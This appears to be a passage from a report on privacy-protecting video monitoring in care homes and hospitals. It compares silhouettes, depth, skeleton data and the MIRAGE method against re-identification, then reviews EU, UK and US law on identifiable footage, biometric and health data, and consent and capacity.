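To make a silhouette, software identifies the pixels that belong to the person and fills them with one colour, leaving only the outline. This removes the face, clothes and skin, so pulse and expression can't be read from the image. The outline can still show whether someone is upright, sitting on the edge of the bed or on the floor.

Most gait-recognition software works with outlines. The best programs described earlier recognise 86 to 93% of people walking in test videos, though they do much worse on unfamiliar footage. A silhouette therefore protects a resident who stays in bed better than one who walks about. Distorting the outline can help. Ul Amin and colleagues describe a method by Hirose and colleagues that cut the accuracy of gait recognition from 100% to 1.57%, but they warn that stronger attackers may still find identifying traits.

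In a depth image, each pixel records distance from the sensor instead of colour. The sensor usually sends out infrared light and calculates the distance from the reflection, so it works in the dark. The image looks like a grey relief of the room. Depth images suit fall detection because they show how high a person is above the floor.

Depth images remove colour and texture, and Ul Amin and colleagues count them among the methods that best combine usefulness with privacy. Some of the evidence for this is weak. For the study of depth cameras in assisted living that they include, they list the privacy measure as "informal" and the attacker as naive. In the operating-room test described earlier, however, software identified staff more reliably from depth images than from ordinary colour video, so a depth camera may reveal more than a normal one when a person's face and clothes are already covered.

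Thermal cameras record the heat that skin, clothes and bedding give off. They work without light and can show a warm body on a cool floor. Low-resolution thermal images lose most fine facial detail, but sharper ones can still show the shape of a face. Ul Amin and colleagues include thermal cameras in a diagram of ways to protect privacy, but none of the methods in their tables uses one.

Radar produces no picture, so nobody could recognise a face from it. The sensor sends out radio waves, and software uses the reflections to calculate the distance and speed of anything that moves. That can be enough to detect a fall, an empty bed or breathing. But the reflections also depend on how a person walks, so radar may share some of the weaknesses of silhouettes, and the absence of a picture doesn't prove that the data can't identify anyone. Ul Amin and colleagues left radar out of their survey, which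 makes it hard to compare with the camera methods.

### Skeleton data and MIRAGE

Skeleton data are the positions of a person's joints over time, which software extracts from video or depth images. A skeleton of 25 joints, each with three coordinates, takes 75 numbers per frame. These numbers are enough to recognise many actions, and they leave out the face, skin and clothes.

A skeleton preserves the lengths of the limbs and the way the person moves. *MIRAGE* (Carr, Che and colleagues, 2026) reports that software could identify the person in 75.4% of unprotected skeleton clips from a group of 40 people. Tracking fewer points on the body may be enough to identify someone. Nair and colleagues, cited in *MIRAGE*, identified 55,541 virtual reality users with 94% accuracy from 100 seconds of head and hand movements.

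MIRAGE tries to hide identity by moving the joints. If s_t is the skeleton in frame t, the output is

ŝ_t = s_t + βδ_t

where δ_t is a correction that a neural network calculates from the frames so far, and β sets its strength. During training, the network competes with classifiers that try to identify the person and cooperates with classifiers that try to name the action. The training also penalises unrealistic movement and large changes in the length of the bones. On average, the joints end up 21 centimetres from where they were, with the largest shifts in the legs. Because the network doesn't need future frames, it can process live data.

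The main test used NTU RGB+D 60, a collection of laboratory recordings in which 40 people perform everyday actions. Carr and colleagues trained and tested on different camera views of the same people. An ordinary recogniser identified 10.4% of the MIRAGE clips. An adaptive attacker with the same kind of software identified 43.4%, and the strongest adaptive attacker identified 49.3%, against 72.8% for that type of software on unprotected skeletons. Chance was 2.5%. The share of the strongest attacker's advantage over chance that MIRAGE removed was therefore

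(72.8 − 49.3) ÷ (72.8 − 2.5) = 33%

Someone who saw only the ordinary test would think that MIRAGE hides nearly everyone.

How much MIRAGE reduces usefulness also depends on how the recognition software was trained. Software trained on normal skeletons recognised 89.1% of actions before MIRAGE was applied and 37.0% after. Retraining it on MIRAGE's output raised this to 83.9%. A supplier would therefore have to retrain a care home's existing fall detector before using it with MIRAGE. The 83.9% is an average over 49 actions, so we can't tell from it how often the software would miss a fall. With the correction turned down to 30%, the original software recognised 77.7% of actions, but an adaptive attacker could then identify the person in 59.6% of clips.

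Carr and colleagues compared MIRAGE with an older method by Moon and colleagues that corrects each frame separately. The older method preserved almost all the accuracy of action recognition, at 88.7%, but an adaptive attacker still identified 69.4% of clips. A third method, DisentangledTMR, transfers the movement to another person's skeleton and so replaces the limb lengths. The adaptive attacker identified only 12.2% of these clips, but retrained software recognised only 55.4% of actions. DisentangledTMR also needs the complete clip before it can start, so it can't be used for live alerts.

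Some people were much easier to identify than the averages suggest. With one ordinary recogniser, the most exposed person was identifiable in 43.9% of clips, compared with fewer than 2% for the typical person. The same two people were the most exposed for seven of the 12 recognisers. Carr and colleagues don't say what made them stand out. In a care home, the natural worry is that residents with an unusual gait or build would be most exposed.

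The results were better on ETRI-Activity3D, a dataset made to help robots recognise older people's daily activities, which is closer to a care setting. Among 100 people, an adaptive attacker identified the person in 17.8% of MIRAGE clips, down from 45.6% without protection but still far above the 1% expected by chance. Retrained software recognised 84.9% of actions, compared with 90.8% without protection. Carr and colleagues say that nobody should tell the people filmed that MIRAGE anonymises the footage, and recommend combining it with limits on who can access the data and how long they are kept.

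### What privacy costs in usefulness

Ul Amin and colleagues sort the methods in their survey by how much accuracy they give up for privacy. Skeleton and depth methods do best, with 85 to 95% accuracy on actions and a 60 to 80% improvement in privacy. Methods that train a network to remove identity from ordinary video reach 70 to 85% accuracy for a 60 to 70% improvement. Differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise during training and gives a mathematical guarantee, does worst. In the one study they rely on, accuracy fell from about 98% to 76% with a loose guarantee and 45% with a strict one. That guarantee protects the people whose videos trained the software, so it wouldn't hide a patient filmed by the finished system.

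The ranking is only a rough guide. Ul Amin and colleagues point out that no two of the papers used the same evaluation protocol. An "improvement in privacy" may mean that software got worse at guessing someone's sex or age, which is weak evidence of whether it could pick that person out of a group of 40. Skeletons also look much less private in the tests by Carr and colleagues than in the survey's ranking.

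The table compares the methods using the results above. Each percentage is the share a recogniser got right. The rows come from different tests, so small differences between them mean nothing. A dash means there is no separate ordinary test, because the recogniser was trained on that kind of data from the start.

| Method | What care staff or software can still use | Ordinary recogniser | Recogniser trained on the output |
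|---|---|---|---|
| Light blur | Posture, movement, visitors | 57% of digits, or 84% after reversal | 84% of digits |
| Pixelation, 4 × 4 blocks | Posture, movement, visitors | 26% of digits | 55% of digits |
| Synthetic face | Body movement, often expression, rarely pulse | From about 0.1% to 100% of faces, depending on the method and the test | Rarely tested |
| Silhouette | Posture, falls, leaving the bed | – | 86–93% of walkers in test videos |
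| Depth image | Posture, falls, leaving the bed | – | 86% among 13 people |
| Thermal image | Presence, posture | Not compared | Not compared |
| Radar | Presence, movement, breathing | Not compared | Not compared |
| Unprotected skeleton | 89% of actions | – | 75% among 40 people |
| Skeleton after MIRAGE | 84% of actions, after retraining | 10% among 40 people | 43–49% among 40 people |
| Skeleton after DisentangledTMR | 55% of actions, after retraining | 22% among 40 people | 12% among 40 people |

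How much hiding identity impairs monitoring depends mostly on the task. A bed-exit alarm needs only the body's rough position, so it works just as well with the face hidden. Measuring pulse from skin colour requires a clear view of bare skin. A hospital that uses one camera for both will capture that level of detail all day and night, even if staff check the pulse only a few times.

### Blurring on the screen and protection in the camera

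Two systems can show a nurse the same blurred figure but offer very different protection. If the software blurs the picture only when sending it to the screen, a clear version exists elsewhere in the system. Oxevision works this way, since staff can also open a clear view and the trust can keep clear footage. The pixelation spares the patient some embarrassment when a nurse responds to an alert, but it doesn't protect against someone who obtains the clear recording, because that person doesn't need to reverse the pixelation.

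The alternative is to use a camera that never produces an identifiable picture. The survey by Wei and colleagues describes cameras that capture as few as 16 by 12 pixels, so that a face takes up 2 by 2 pixels or less. Researchers have trained software to recognise activities from such video. Others have designed lenses that scramble or blur the image before it reaches the sensor. These methods obscure the whole picture, so they don't depend on software finding the patient's face in every frame, and there is no clear video for a hacker or a curious employee to open.

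Some cameras could use a built-in chip to extract a skeleton or hide the face and then delete the original frame, so the clear picture would exist only briefly, inside the camera. Ul Amin and colleagues list one program, EAST, that masks faces and runs at 37 frames a second on a small device. The patient would still have to trust that the camera deletes the original frames and that a later software update won't start saving them. If the lens or sensor can't capture a face, a software update alone can't make the camera record one.

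Protection built into the camera may also be reversible. Wei and colleagues want researchers to test such designs against deblurring and against software that reconstructs faces from low-resolution images, and note that the designs can still reveal general body shape. Built-in protection is also much less flexible, because a special lens requires new hardware, while a hospital can add a screen blur to cameras it already owns and adjust the strength later.

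The biggest drawback of very low resolution is that it makes incidents harder to investigate. If a patient has an unexplained injury, video at 16 by 12 pixels may show that two people were in the room but not who they were or what they did. A hospital that keeps clear video can find out, but anyone with access to the recordings can then identify the patient, even when nothing has gone wrong.

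## When the law counts footage as identifiable

European and UK data protection law applies in full to footage if anyone in it is identifiable, and not at all otherwise. When it applies, the controller needs a legal ground for filming people, has to tell them about it, and usually has to give them a copy if they ask. American health-privacy law also distinguishes identifiable from unidentifiable footage, but draws the line in a different place.

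### Means reasonably likely to be used

The EU's main law on personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers information about anyone who can be identified, directly or indirectly. The UK kept almost the same law after leaving the EU. Under recital 26, an explanatory passage in the GDPR, deciding whether a person is identifiable requires considering all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, including singling them out from a group. That likelihood depends on cost, time and the technology available.

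A viewer who can tell a resident apart from the other 39 can therefore identify her, even without knowing her name. A purely theoretical chance of identification doesn't count, though. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a means of identification is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it or if it would take disproportionate time, money and labour.

When judging whether people are identifiable, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, suggests imagining a "motivated intruder" who is competent and determined but normally has no specialist skills or equipment. Such an intruder is less capable than an adaptive attacker. On a ward, however, the people most likely to identify a patient are staff and relatives, who can do so without software.

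Oxevision's pixelated view is therefore personal data when the trust holds it, however large the pixels are, even though Cozens described it as not identifiable. Blurring may help the trust comply with the law, but the law still applies to the blurred picture.

### EDPS v SRB

The same pixelated clip may not be personal data for a company that receives it without the room number. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU confirmed that the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another.

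The case arose from the failure of a Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It then sent 1,104 of their comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, explains that Deloitte saw codes instead of names, and that only the SRB could link the two. Some commenters complained that the SRB had never told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed with them. He argued that pseudonymised data, which can be linked back to a person using extra information, are always personal data because that information exists somewhere.

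The Court rejected this argument. The comments were still personal data for the SRB, which had the key. They might not be personal data for Deloitte, but only if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the authors in some other way, such as by cross-checking the comments against other information. The Court didn't decide whether Deloitte met these conditions, and sent the case back to the lower court.

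The ruling also limits what an organisation can gain by coding its data. The SRB had to tell people about Deloitte even if the comments were not personal data for Deloitte. That duty applies when the controller collects the data, and the SRB could identify everyone at that point. If an organisation passes impersonal data to someone who can identify the people concerned, the data become personal for the recipient and, indirectly, for the organisation.

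The judgment interprets the data protection rules for EU institutions, but Chiara notes that the GDPR's definition of personal data is essentially identical and has to be read the same way. British courts don't have to follow the judgment, but they may take it into account. The Information Commissioner's Office had already taken a similar approach in its guidance on anonymisation.

### A care home and its software supplier

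Suppose a care home with single rooms sends skeleton clips to the company that makes its fall detector. Each clip has a random code, and only the home has the list that links codes to rooms. The clips are personal data for the home, and it has to tell residents that the company receives them.

Whether the coded clips are personal data for the company depends on what other information it can get. If its engineers can log in to the home's system to fix faults, and can see room numbers or clear video there, the company can undo the coding. If it receives only the clips, it might still identify someone by cross-checking them against other information, such as an email in which the home complains that the software missed Mr Jones's fall on Tuesday. A company that also has named clips of the same residents could use those to train a recogniser to identify people in the coded clips.

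The home's contract could forbid the company to identify anyone. That would help, but the Court referred to identification that the law prohibits, and it is less clear how much a private agreement counts.

The supplier is usually a processor, not a controller, which creates another uncertainty. The EDPS argued that Deloitte was a processor too, but raised this too late for the Court to consider it. Chiara describes two readings. Under the first, a processor that can't identify anyone doesn't hold personal data, so the GDPR's rules for processors don't apply to it. In theory it could reuse the clips to train software, provided the home had told residents it might. Under the second, the processor acts for the controller, so what matters is whether the controller can identify the residents.

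The second reading seems to fit a fall detector better. The company analyses the clips so that staff can help a particular resident, and the home can always identify that resident. If the company wants the clips for its own research, it is no longer acting only for the home, and the argument for judging it separately is stronger.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposed text, which Chiara reproduces, information would not be personal for an organisation that can't identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. This is close to the ruling, but the text adds that the information would not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person. The fall-detector company could then give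 coded clips to a researcher who used to work at the home, and the clips would still not be personal data for the company.

Supporters of the change think regulators have stretched the GDPR too far. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that they have turned it into a "law of everything". Chiara also sees the case for limits, and thinks the GDPR's full set of duties unnecessarily burdens an organisation that really can't identify anyone. The data protection authorities opposed the change. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

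The EU's member states have rejected the new definition. Their February 2026 draft left it out, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Contrary to the new definition, a June draft in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) states that data passed on to others can become personal for both the sender and the recipient. In October the member states agreed their final position, which keeps the current definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation and on when someone is identifiable, as The Brussels Times reported in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

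The European Parliament had not agreed its own position by then, so negotiations between the two could not begin. Marina Kaljurand, one of the members leading its work on the package, doesn't want to amend the definition either (Tar, 2026, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*). The Commission's version therefore looks unlikely to become law, and a care home should base its plans on the existing definition and the 2025 ruling.

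### When video becomes biometric data

Biometric data are personal data that result from specific technical processing of someone's bodily or behavioural traits and that allow or confirm their unique identification. An ordinary video of a face doesn't meet this definition, even if every nurse recognises the patient, because nobody has processed the face in that way. The same is true of photographs under Recital 51 of the GDPR.

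Video becomes a source of biometric data when face-recognition software compares a face in it with a stored one, for example to check that the right patient is in the bed. The same would be true of gait if software used it to tell a resident from her roommate. The GDPR treats biometric data as a special category when the controller uses them to identify someone uniquely. The controller then needs to meet a further legal condition as well as having an ordinary legal ground.

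Much of what cameras do in care settings falls short of this. A program that counts people in a room doesn't need to identify them, and a program that blurs faces only has to detect them. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, gives a similar example in its guidelines on video devices. A shop that estimates customers' age and sex to choose advertisements is not using specially protected biometric data if the software only sorts people into groups and doesn't create templates to identify them.

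Skeleton data are harder to classify. They may meet the definition of biometric data, because software produces them by technical processing of footage of the body and they can allow identification. But a home that uses them only to detect falls is not trying to identify anyone, so they would probably not get the special protection given to biometric data. They would get it if the home later ran a gait recogniser on the same files to identify residents.

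### What the setting reveals

A hospital often can't avoid the stricter rules by not using face recognition, because health data are also specially protected. The GDPR's definition of health data includes information about health care that reveals something about a person's health. A recognisable person asleep in a bed on a psychiatric ward is almost certainly a patient, so the picture reveals that they are receiving psychiatric care, even if they look well.

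The Court of Justice interprets health data broadly. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that online orders for medicines that only pharmacies may sell are health data, even if the medicines need no prescription and the customer might have bought them for someone else. A patient's presence in a hospital bed seems to be stronger evidence about their health than such an order.

Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, footage is not specially protected merely because it shows someone wearing glasses or using a wheelchair. A camera in a hospital car park films people who could be patients, staff or visitors, and the hospital doesn't use it to learn about their health. Care-home footage is less clear-cut, because living in a care home suggests that a person needs help, and living in its dementia unit suggests a diagnosis.

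A camera that measures pulse, or records how long someone spends in the bathroom in case they have collapsed, is meant to collect information about health. Its results are therefore health data as long as someone can identify the patient.

### Two ways to de-identify under HIPAA

The main health-privacy law in the United States is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). It covers health insurers, most hospitals and doctors, and the contractors that handle patient information for them. It doesn't cover a relative who puts a camera in a resident's room, and it may not cover an assisted-living home that doesn't bill insurers electronically for health care. HIPAA's privacy rules stop applying to information once an organisation has de-identified it in one of two permitted ways.

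The first way, known as Safe Harbor, is to remove 18 types of identifier. These include names, full-face photographs "and any comparable images", biometric identifiers such as fingerprints and voiceprints, medical record numbers, and device serial numbers. They also include dates that relate directly to the patient, except for the year, and locations smaller than a state, except for some shortened postcodes. The last type is any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code.

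For video, that means hiding the face, deleting the date and time from the corner of the picture, and probably removing the room number. The rule doesn't define "comparable images". A sharp profile would presumably count, but it is unclear whether a full-body picture with only the face blurred would. A rare tattoo or a very unusual gait could count as a unique characteristic.

Safe Harbor also requires that the organisation have no actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining information to identify the patient. The Department of Health and Human Services says in its guidance that knowing about re-identification research doesn't by itself count as actual knowledge. A hospital could therefore know that recognisers can often identify people from skeleton data and still use Safe Harbor, unless the skeleton's proportions or movements count as a unique characteristic. The European test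 is harder to satisfy because it takes account of the available technology.

The second way is expert determination. Someone with suitable statistical and scientific knowledge must conclude that there is a "very small" risk that the expected recipient could identify a patient from the information, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must also document the methods and results. The Department sets no numerical threshold for "very small", and the expert may choose to approve the data for a limited time.

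Expert determination seems better suited to video, because the expert can test how well an adaptive attacker can identify people and consider who will receive the files. For instance, the expert might approve sharing silhouettes of patients in bed with one university but not publishing them. If recognition software had identified people in nearly half of the test clips, the expert would find it difficult to call the risk very small, unless the recipient had no labelled clips to learn from.

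European and American law differ most in how they treat the organisation that made the footage. A European hospital that keeps a key to its coded clips still holds personal data. An American hospital may keep a key and still treat its own copies as de-identified, as long as it doesn't derive the codes from patient information or disclose the key or how it works.

### Illinois and the exclusion for health care

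Patients can't sue a hospital under HIPAA, but Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (2008) lets individuals sue for $1,000 per negligent violation and $5,000 per intentional or reckless one. The act requires a private company to give written notice and get a written release before it collects a biometric identifier, which means a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of the retina, iris, hand geometry or face geometry. The definition excludes photographs and physical descriptions, and it doesn't include gait. Ordinary bedroom video therefore seems to fall outside the law until software scans the geometry of a face.

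The law also excludes information captured "from a patient in a health care setting" and information collected, used or stored for treatment, payment or operations under HIPAA.

*Mosby v. Ingalls Memorial Hospital* (2023) concerned the second kind. Nurses had sued hospitals that made them scan their fingerprints to open medication cabinets. The nurses argued that the exclusion protected only patients' information, which HIPAA already covers. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the exclusion can also cover health workers' biometric data if the hospital uses them for treatment, payment or operations as HIPAA defines those terms. The court added that the exclusion doesn't cover everything an employer collects from health workers.

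A hospital that scans patients' faces to confirm who is in which bed therefore has a strong defence. Scanning nurses' faces to record who gave a drug seems similar to using the cabinets in *Mosby*. Scanning nurses' faces only to check when they arrive at work is harder to connect to treatment. In care homes, a resident receiving skilled nursing is probably a patient in a health care setting, but this is less clear for someone in assisted living who mainly gets help with meals and washing.

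Two developments since *Mosby* have narrowed companies' legal liability. In August 2024 Illinois amended the law so that a person whose biometric data a company collects repeatedly in the same way can recover damages only once. The state's Supreme Court had previously held in another case that every scan was a separate violation, so a company whose camera scanned a face all day would have faced ruinous damages. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court in California held that Facebook's numerical summaries of faces were not biometric identifiers when the company couldn't use them to identify the people shown. Illinois courts don't have to follow that decision, but if they did, face-blurring software that only locates faces would carry fairly little legal risk.

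### Five outputs of one camera

The table applies the European and American tests to a care home with single rooms. In this example, the home knows who sleeps where, and HIPAA covers the home. The supplier has no access to the home's other records. It wants the data for its own research, so it is not simply the home's processor. The pictures and skeletons carry random codes and no dates, while the log contains times and room numbers.

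| Output | EU and UK: the home | EU and UK: the supplier | HIPAA: Safe Harbor | HIPAA: expert determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw video | Personal and health data | Personal and health data, because faces are visible | Not de-identified | Very unlikely |
| Face-blurred video | Personal and health data | Probably personal, because body, clothes and belongings remain | Unsettled | Possible, but difficult |
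| Silhouette | Personal and health data | Unsettled, and more likely personal if the resident walks | Probably de-identified, unless the outline or gait is unique | Possible, especially for residents in bed |
| Skeleton data | Personal and health data | Unsettled, and depends on access to labelled clips | Probably de-identified, unless proportions or gait are unique | Possible, but difficult without extra protection |
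| Alert log by room number | Personal and health data | Probably not personal if the supplier can't find out who has which room | Not de-identified, because of the times and probably the room numbers | Possible if the home removes or coarsens them |

The home's column is the same for every output because the home can link each output to a room and so to a resident. That could change if the home deleted the clear video, the codes and every record of who slept where. Even then, staff might recognise a resident in a silhouette by their walk.

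The supplier's column is the least settled, because the Court of Justice has not ruled on how readily a company could identify people from silhouettes or skeletons. As recognition software improves, a company that couldn't reasonably identify anyone in 2026 may be able to do so in 2030 with the same files, so it would have to reassess them for as long as it kept them.

The log contains no pictures, but a single detail can make it identifiable. If a relative writes to the supplier about a missed alert for her mother in room 6, the supplier can link the mother to every earlier entry for that room since she moved in.

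## What valid consent to being filmed requires

The patient's consent is usually not the legal ground for processing identifiable footage. The patient's agreement matters more under the law on care and private life, which determines whether the camera should be in the room.

### Two kinds of permission

Consent is one of six legal grounds for processing personal data under the GDPR. An NHS hospital would normally rely on its public task instead, meaning that it needs the data to do the job the law gives it. A private care home might rely on its legitimate interests, which it has to weigh against the resident's. Processing health data requires a further condition, which can also be met without consent if the controller needs the data to provide health or social care. In the US, HIPAA similarly lets a hospital use patient information for treatment without written permission.

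Regulators doubt that consent is a valid legal ground for filming when the person depends on the organisation. Under recital 43 of the GDPR, consent is not a valid ground if a clear imbalance between the person and the controller makes free consent unlikely, particularly when the controller is a public authority. A patient who relies on a ward for food, medicine and eventual discharge is in that position. A hospital that relies on consent also has to stop filming when the patient withdraws it, so asking for consent is misleading if the hospital intends to continue anyway.

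A legal ground for processing the data doesn't by itself entitle anyone to put a camera in a bedroom. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, and a public body such as an NHS trust may interfere with it only if the interference is lawful, necessary and proportionate. Staff also need the patient's agreement, or other legal authority, for what they do as part of care. A resident who signs a care-home contract might be agreeing to the service without giving consent under the GDPR.

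An opt-in system keeps the camera off until the person agrees, while an opt-out system keeps it on until they object. Silence is not consent under the GDPR, so an opt-out system needs a legal ground other than consent. Patients can still object to the processing, and a hospital that relies on its public task must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue.

### How consent can fail

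People can consent only to what they know about. The Mental Welfare Commission for Scotland's *Decisions about technology* (2025) notes that infrared devices for measuring pulse may also monitor movement and show staff short bursts of video. A patient who has been told only about the pulse measurement hasn't consented to the video. *Ethical issues in using ambient intelligence in health-care settings* (Martinez-Martin and colleagues, 2021) treats informed consent as one of the main ethical problems with sensors that collect data continuously. The patient consents once, but the sensors go on to record events the patient couldn't foresee at the time.

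Patients may not understand even a full explanation. For *Engaging experts by experience about the role of digital technology*, the charity Rethink Mental Illness asked 15 people who had used mental health services about digital technology in general. Some doubted that patients would fully understand what they were agreeing to. They also said that someone with psychosis or paranoia might experience any monitoring as surveillance. Staff would find it difficult to explain a camera to a patient who already believes that people are watching them.

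Voluntariness is the hardest requirement to meet. The clinicians who want a detained patient to accept the camera may also decide about leave and discharge, so refusing can seem risky even if staff would accept a refusal. Participants in Rethink's discussions worried that information from monitoring could count against patients when staff assess them for detention. Someone who arrives in crisis may agree to a camera in the same hour as a blood test and a bag search, without noticing that the camera is optional. A care-home resident may agree because she fears losing her place, and she may have no realistic alternative if the contract makes the camera a condition of living there.

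The UK Department of Health and Social Care's guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), lists less obvious pressures, including fear of consequences, sedating medication and not wanting to be a burden. The Department wrote the list for judging whether people accept their living arrangements, but it applies just as well to cameras. Detained patients can sometimes give valid consent despite these pressures. Their consent is more convincing if people on the same ward who refuse get the same room and the same care.

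Consent must also be reversible, and the GDPR requires that withdrawing it be as easy as giving it. A patient can't reach a camera near the ceiling to unplug it. The Mental Welfare Commission warns that a camera may threaten privacy whether or not it is active, so some people won't feel that they have withdrawn consent until someone covers or removes the camera. A resident who has forgotten that the camera exists can't withdraw consent unless someone reminds her.

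### Capacity under the Mental Capacity Act

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets the test of capacity for people aged 16 and over. Staff must presume that the person has capacity and take all practicable steps to help them decide. For a camera, that could mean choosing the time of day when the resident is most alert and showing her what appears on the tablet. An unwise decision doesn't prove that she lacks capacity. If staff still have doubts, they work through these steps:

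1. They define the decision. "Can she decide whether to have a camera in her bedroom that alerts staff to falls?" is a suitable question, while "Does she have capacity?" is too general.
2. They ask whether she can understand the relevant information, retain it for long enough to decide, use or weigh it, and communicate her decision by any means. She is unable to decide if she can't do one of these.
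3. They ask whether an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain causes that inability. If she can't decide only because her son is pressing her, she doesn't lack capacity under the Act.
4. They reach a conclusion on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it has to be more likely than not that she lacks capacity.

The UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026) describes Northern Ireland's test as materially the same, although that test also requires the person to "appreciate" the information. For a bedroom camera, the relevant information presumably includes what the camera captures, who can view it, why the home wants the camera, and what would happen without it.

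People most often disagree about whether a resident can weigh the information. A resident who knows she has fallen twice, and says she would rather risk a third fall than have someone see her undress, has weighed it, and the decision is hers. The Alzheimer's Society's *Can I install CCTV at home*, which deals with cameras in people's own homes, says others must respect such a decision even if the family disagrees. A resident who insists she has never fallen, although her wrist is in plaster from a fall, may be unable to use the information.

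A diagnosis of dementia doesn't by itself mean that someone can't consent to being filmed. A person with dementia may remember an explanation for ten minutes, which can be long enough to decide. But they might give a different answer the next day, so a single signature is weak evidence of what they want.

Because patients can regain capacity, staff should normally postpone a decision that can wait. If they decide to use the camera in the meantime, they should ask the patient again after recovery. People can also record their wishes while they are well. The Mental Welfare Commission suggests that a Scottish patient's advance statement, a document about future psychiatric treatment, could cover technology that forms part of that treatment.

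### Who decides when the person can't

In England and Wales, someone else then makes a best-interests decision under the Act. This is a relative if the person has given them lasting power of attorney for health and welfare, or a deputy if the Court of Protection has appointed one with the relevant powers. Otherwise the decision generally falls to whoever is responsible for that part of the person's care, such as the care-home manager. A daughter can't consent just because she is the next of kin, but the manager should consult her. The decision-maker has to consider the person's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, and whether something less restrictive would work. The Court of Protection can settle disputes.

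A camera is sometimes installed before a best-interests decision is made. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *London Borough of Redbridge (22 010 576)* describes a father who put a camera in his son's care-home bedroom in 2013 after belongings went missing or were damaged. A best-interests decision to keep the camera followed in 2014.

The same thing happened to a man whom the psychologist Claire Martin calls David. The court published no judgment, so Martin (2021), in *Risk-averse medical decisions, the right to privacy, and best interests*, relied on notes she took at the hearing. David was 39, had a severe learning disability and epilepsy, and had lived in the same care home for 16 years without a camera. In April 2019 a video monitor was installed in his bedroom to detect seizures at night, apparently within a day of his doctor's recommendation. Nobody held a best-interests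 meeting or consulted his parent, who objected.

The health board argued that the camera didn't distress David. Judge Howells wasn't persuaded, because David's disabilities prevented him from expressing an objection and he was still entitled to privacy. She also took into account that in two years he had had one night-time seizure of the type that prompted the camera's installation, and that staff weren't watching the screen continuously. She put his risk of sudden death from epilepsy at less than 1%. In July 2021 she ruled against the camera and approved checks every 30 minutes with an audio monitor, which she considered less intrusive.

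A relative may also want more filming than the care provider does. *P, A Patient, v The Northern Health And Social Care Trust* (Rooney, 2024) is a Northern Ireland judgment about a 58-year-old man with a profound intellectual disability who often injured himself. The cameras in the lounge of his care-home flat were working, but those in the bedroom and bathroom were switched off. In April 2024 he suffered significant facial injuries. The Official Solicitor, who represents people without capacity in court, watched nearly seven hours of lounge footage with a manager. It showed the man repeatedly injuring himself while carers a few feet away did nothing, and the home's written records didn't match the footage.

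His sister asked the court to have the other cameras switched on, and the Official Solicitor agreed. The health trust and the home opposed this because he was sometimes naked in those rooms or masturbated there. Two psychologists thought that more cameras would let people see how staff handled incidents but wouldn't reduce his self-injury. The judge called the decision finely balanced but refused to have the cameras switched on at that stage because new safeguards, including half-hourly checks and a senior carer in the flat during the day, were less intrusive and should be able to protect the man.

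Both judges asked whether something less intrusive would be enough, and in both cases the alternative involved more visits from staff. A care home with too few staff may find those visits hard to provide, but the camera is still just as intrusive.

### Scotland and the United States

Scottish law doesn't use the term "best interests". Under the Adults with Incapacity (Scotland) Act 2000, an intervention must bring a benefit that the person can't get otherwise and must restrict their freedom as little as possible. Whoever decides must take account of the person's past and present wishes and the views of relevant others, and encourage the person to use and develop their skills.

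Authorising a camera seems to require more formal steps in Scotland than in England. The Mental Welfare Commission advises that an attorney or a court-appointed guardian may need a specific power to authorise monitoring technology. If nobody has authority over the person's welfare, those proposing the camera should consider whether to ask the court for a guardianship order. The Commission believes that the certificate of incapacity doctors use to authorise medical treatment shouldn't cover monitoring technology. In one example, the parents of a 35-year-old woman with a learning disability want a video monitor in her bedroom so that someone can check on her at night. The Commission calls this intrusive and recommends legal advice.

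In the United States, who can decide for a person who lacks capacity depends on the state. The person may have named a health-care agent, or a court may have appointed a guardian. If not, most states let relatives make medical decisions, usually starting with the spouse. These surrogates generally have to choose what the person would have chosen or, if they don't know, what is in the person's best interests. English decision-makers also consider evidence of the person's past wishes, but as part of a wider judgment about what is best now.

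A relative's authority over medical treatment may not include consenting to a camera, so some state laws specify who can consent. Illinois, for example, lets a representative consent for a nursing-home resident who can't understand electronic monitoring, but only if the resident hasn't objected. The representative must first ask the resident, in front of an employee, whether they want to be monitored. The resident can refuse orally or visually, so a shake of the head should be enough.

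### Assent, objection and the end of Cheshire West

Assent is agreement from someone who lacks the capacity to consent. Both assent and objection are evidence of what the person wants, but assent doesn't replace a decision by someone with authority. Compliance without clear assent or objection may mean only that the person has given up or doesn't know they can refuse. The Department of Health and Social Care warns staff against treating compliance as consent and asks them to look at behaviour as well as words.

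In June 2026 the UK Supreme Court gave such signs more legal weight when it overruled its 2014 decision in *Cheshire West*. Under that decision, someone was confined if they were under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave. If they also lacked capacity to agree to their living arrangements, the law generally treated them as deprived of their liberty, however happy they seemed. That triggered safeguards, including an independent assessment and a right to go to court.

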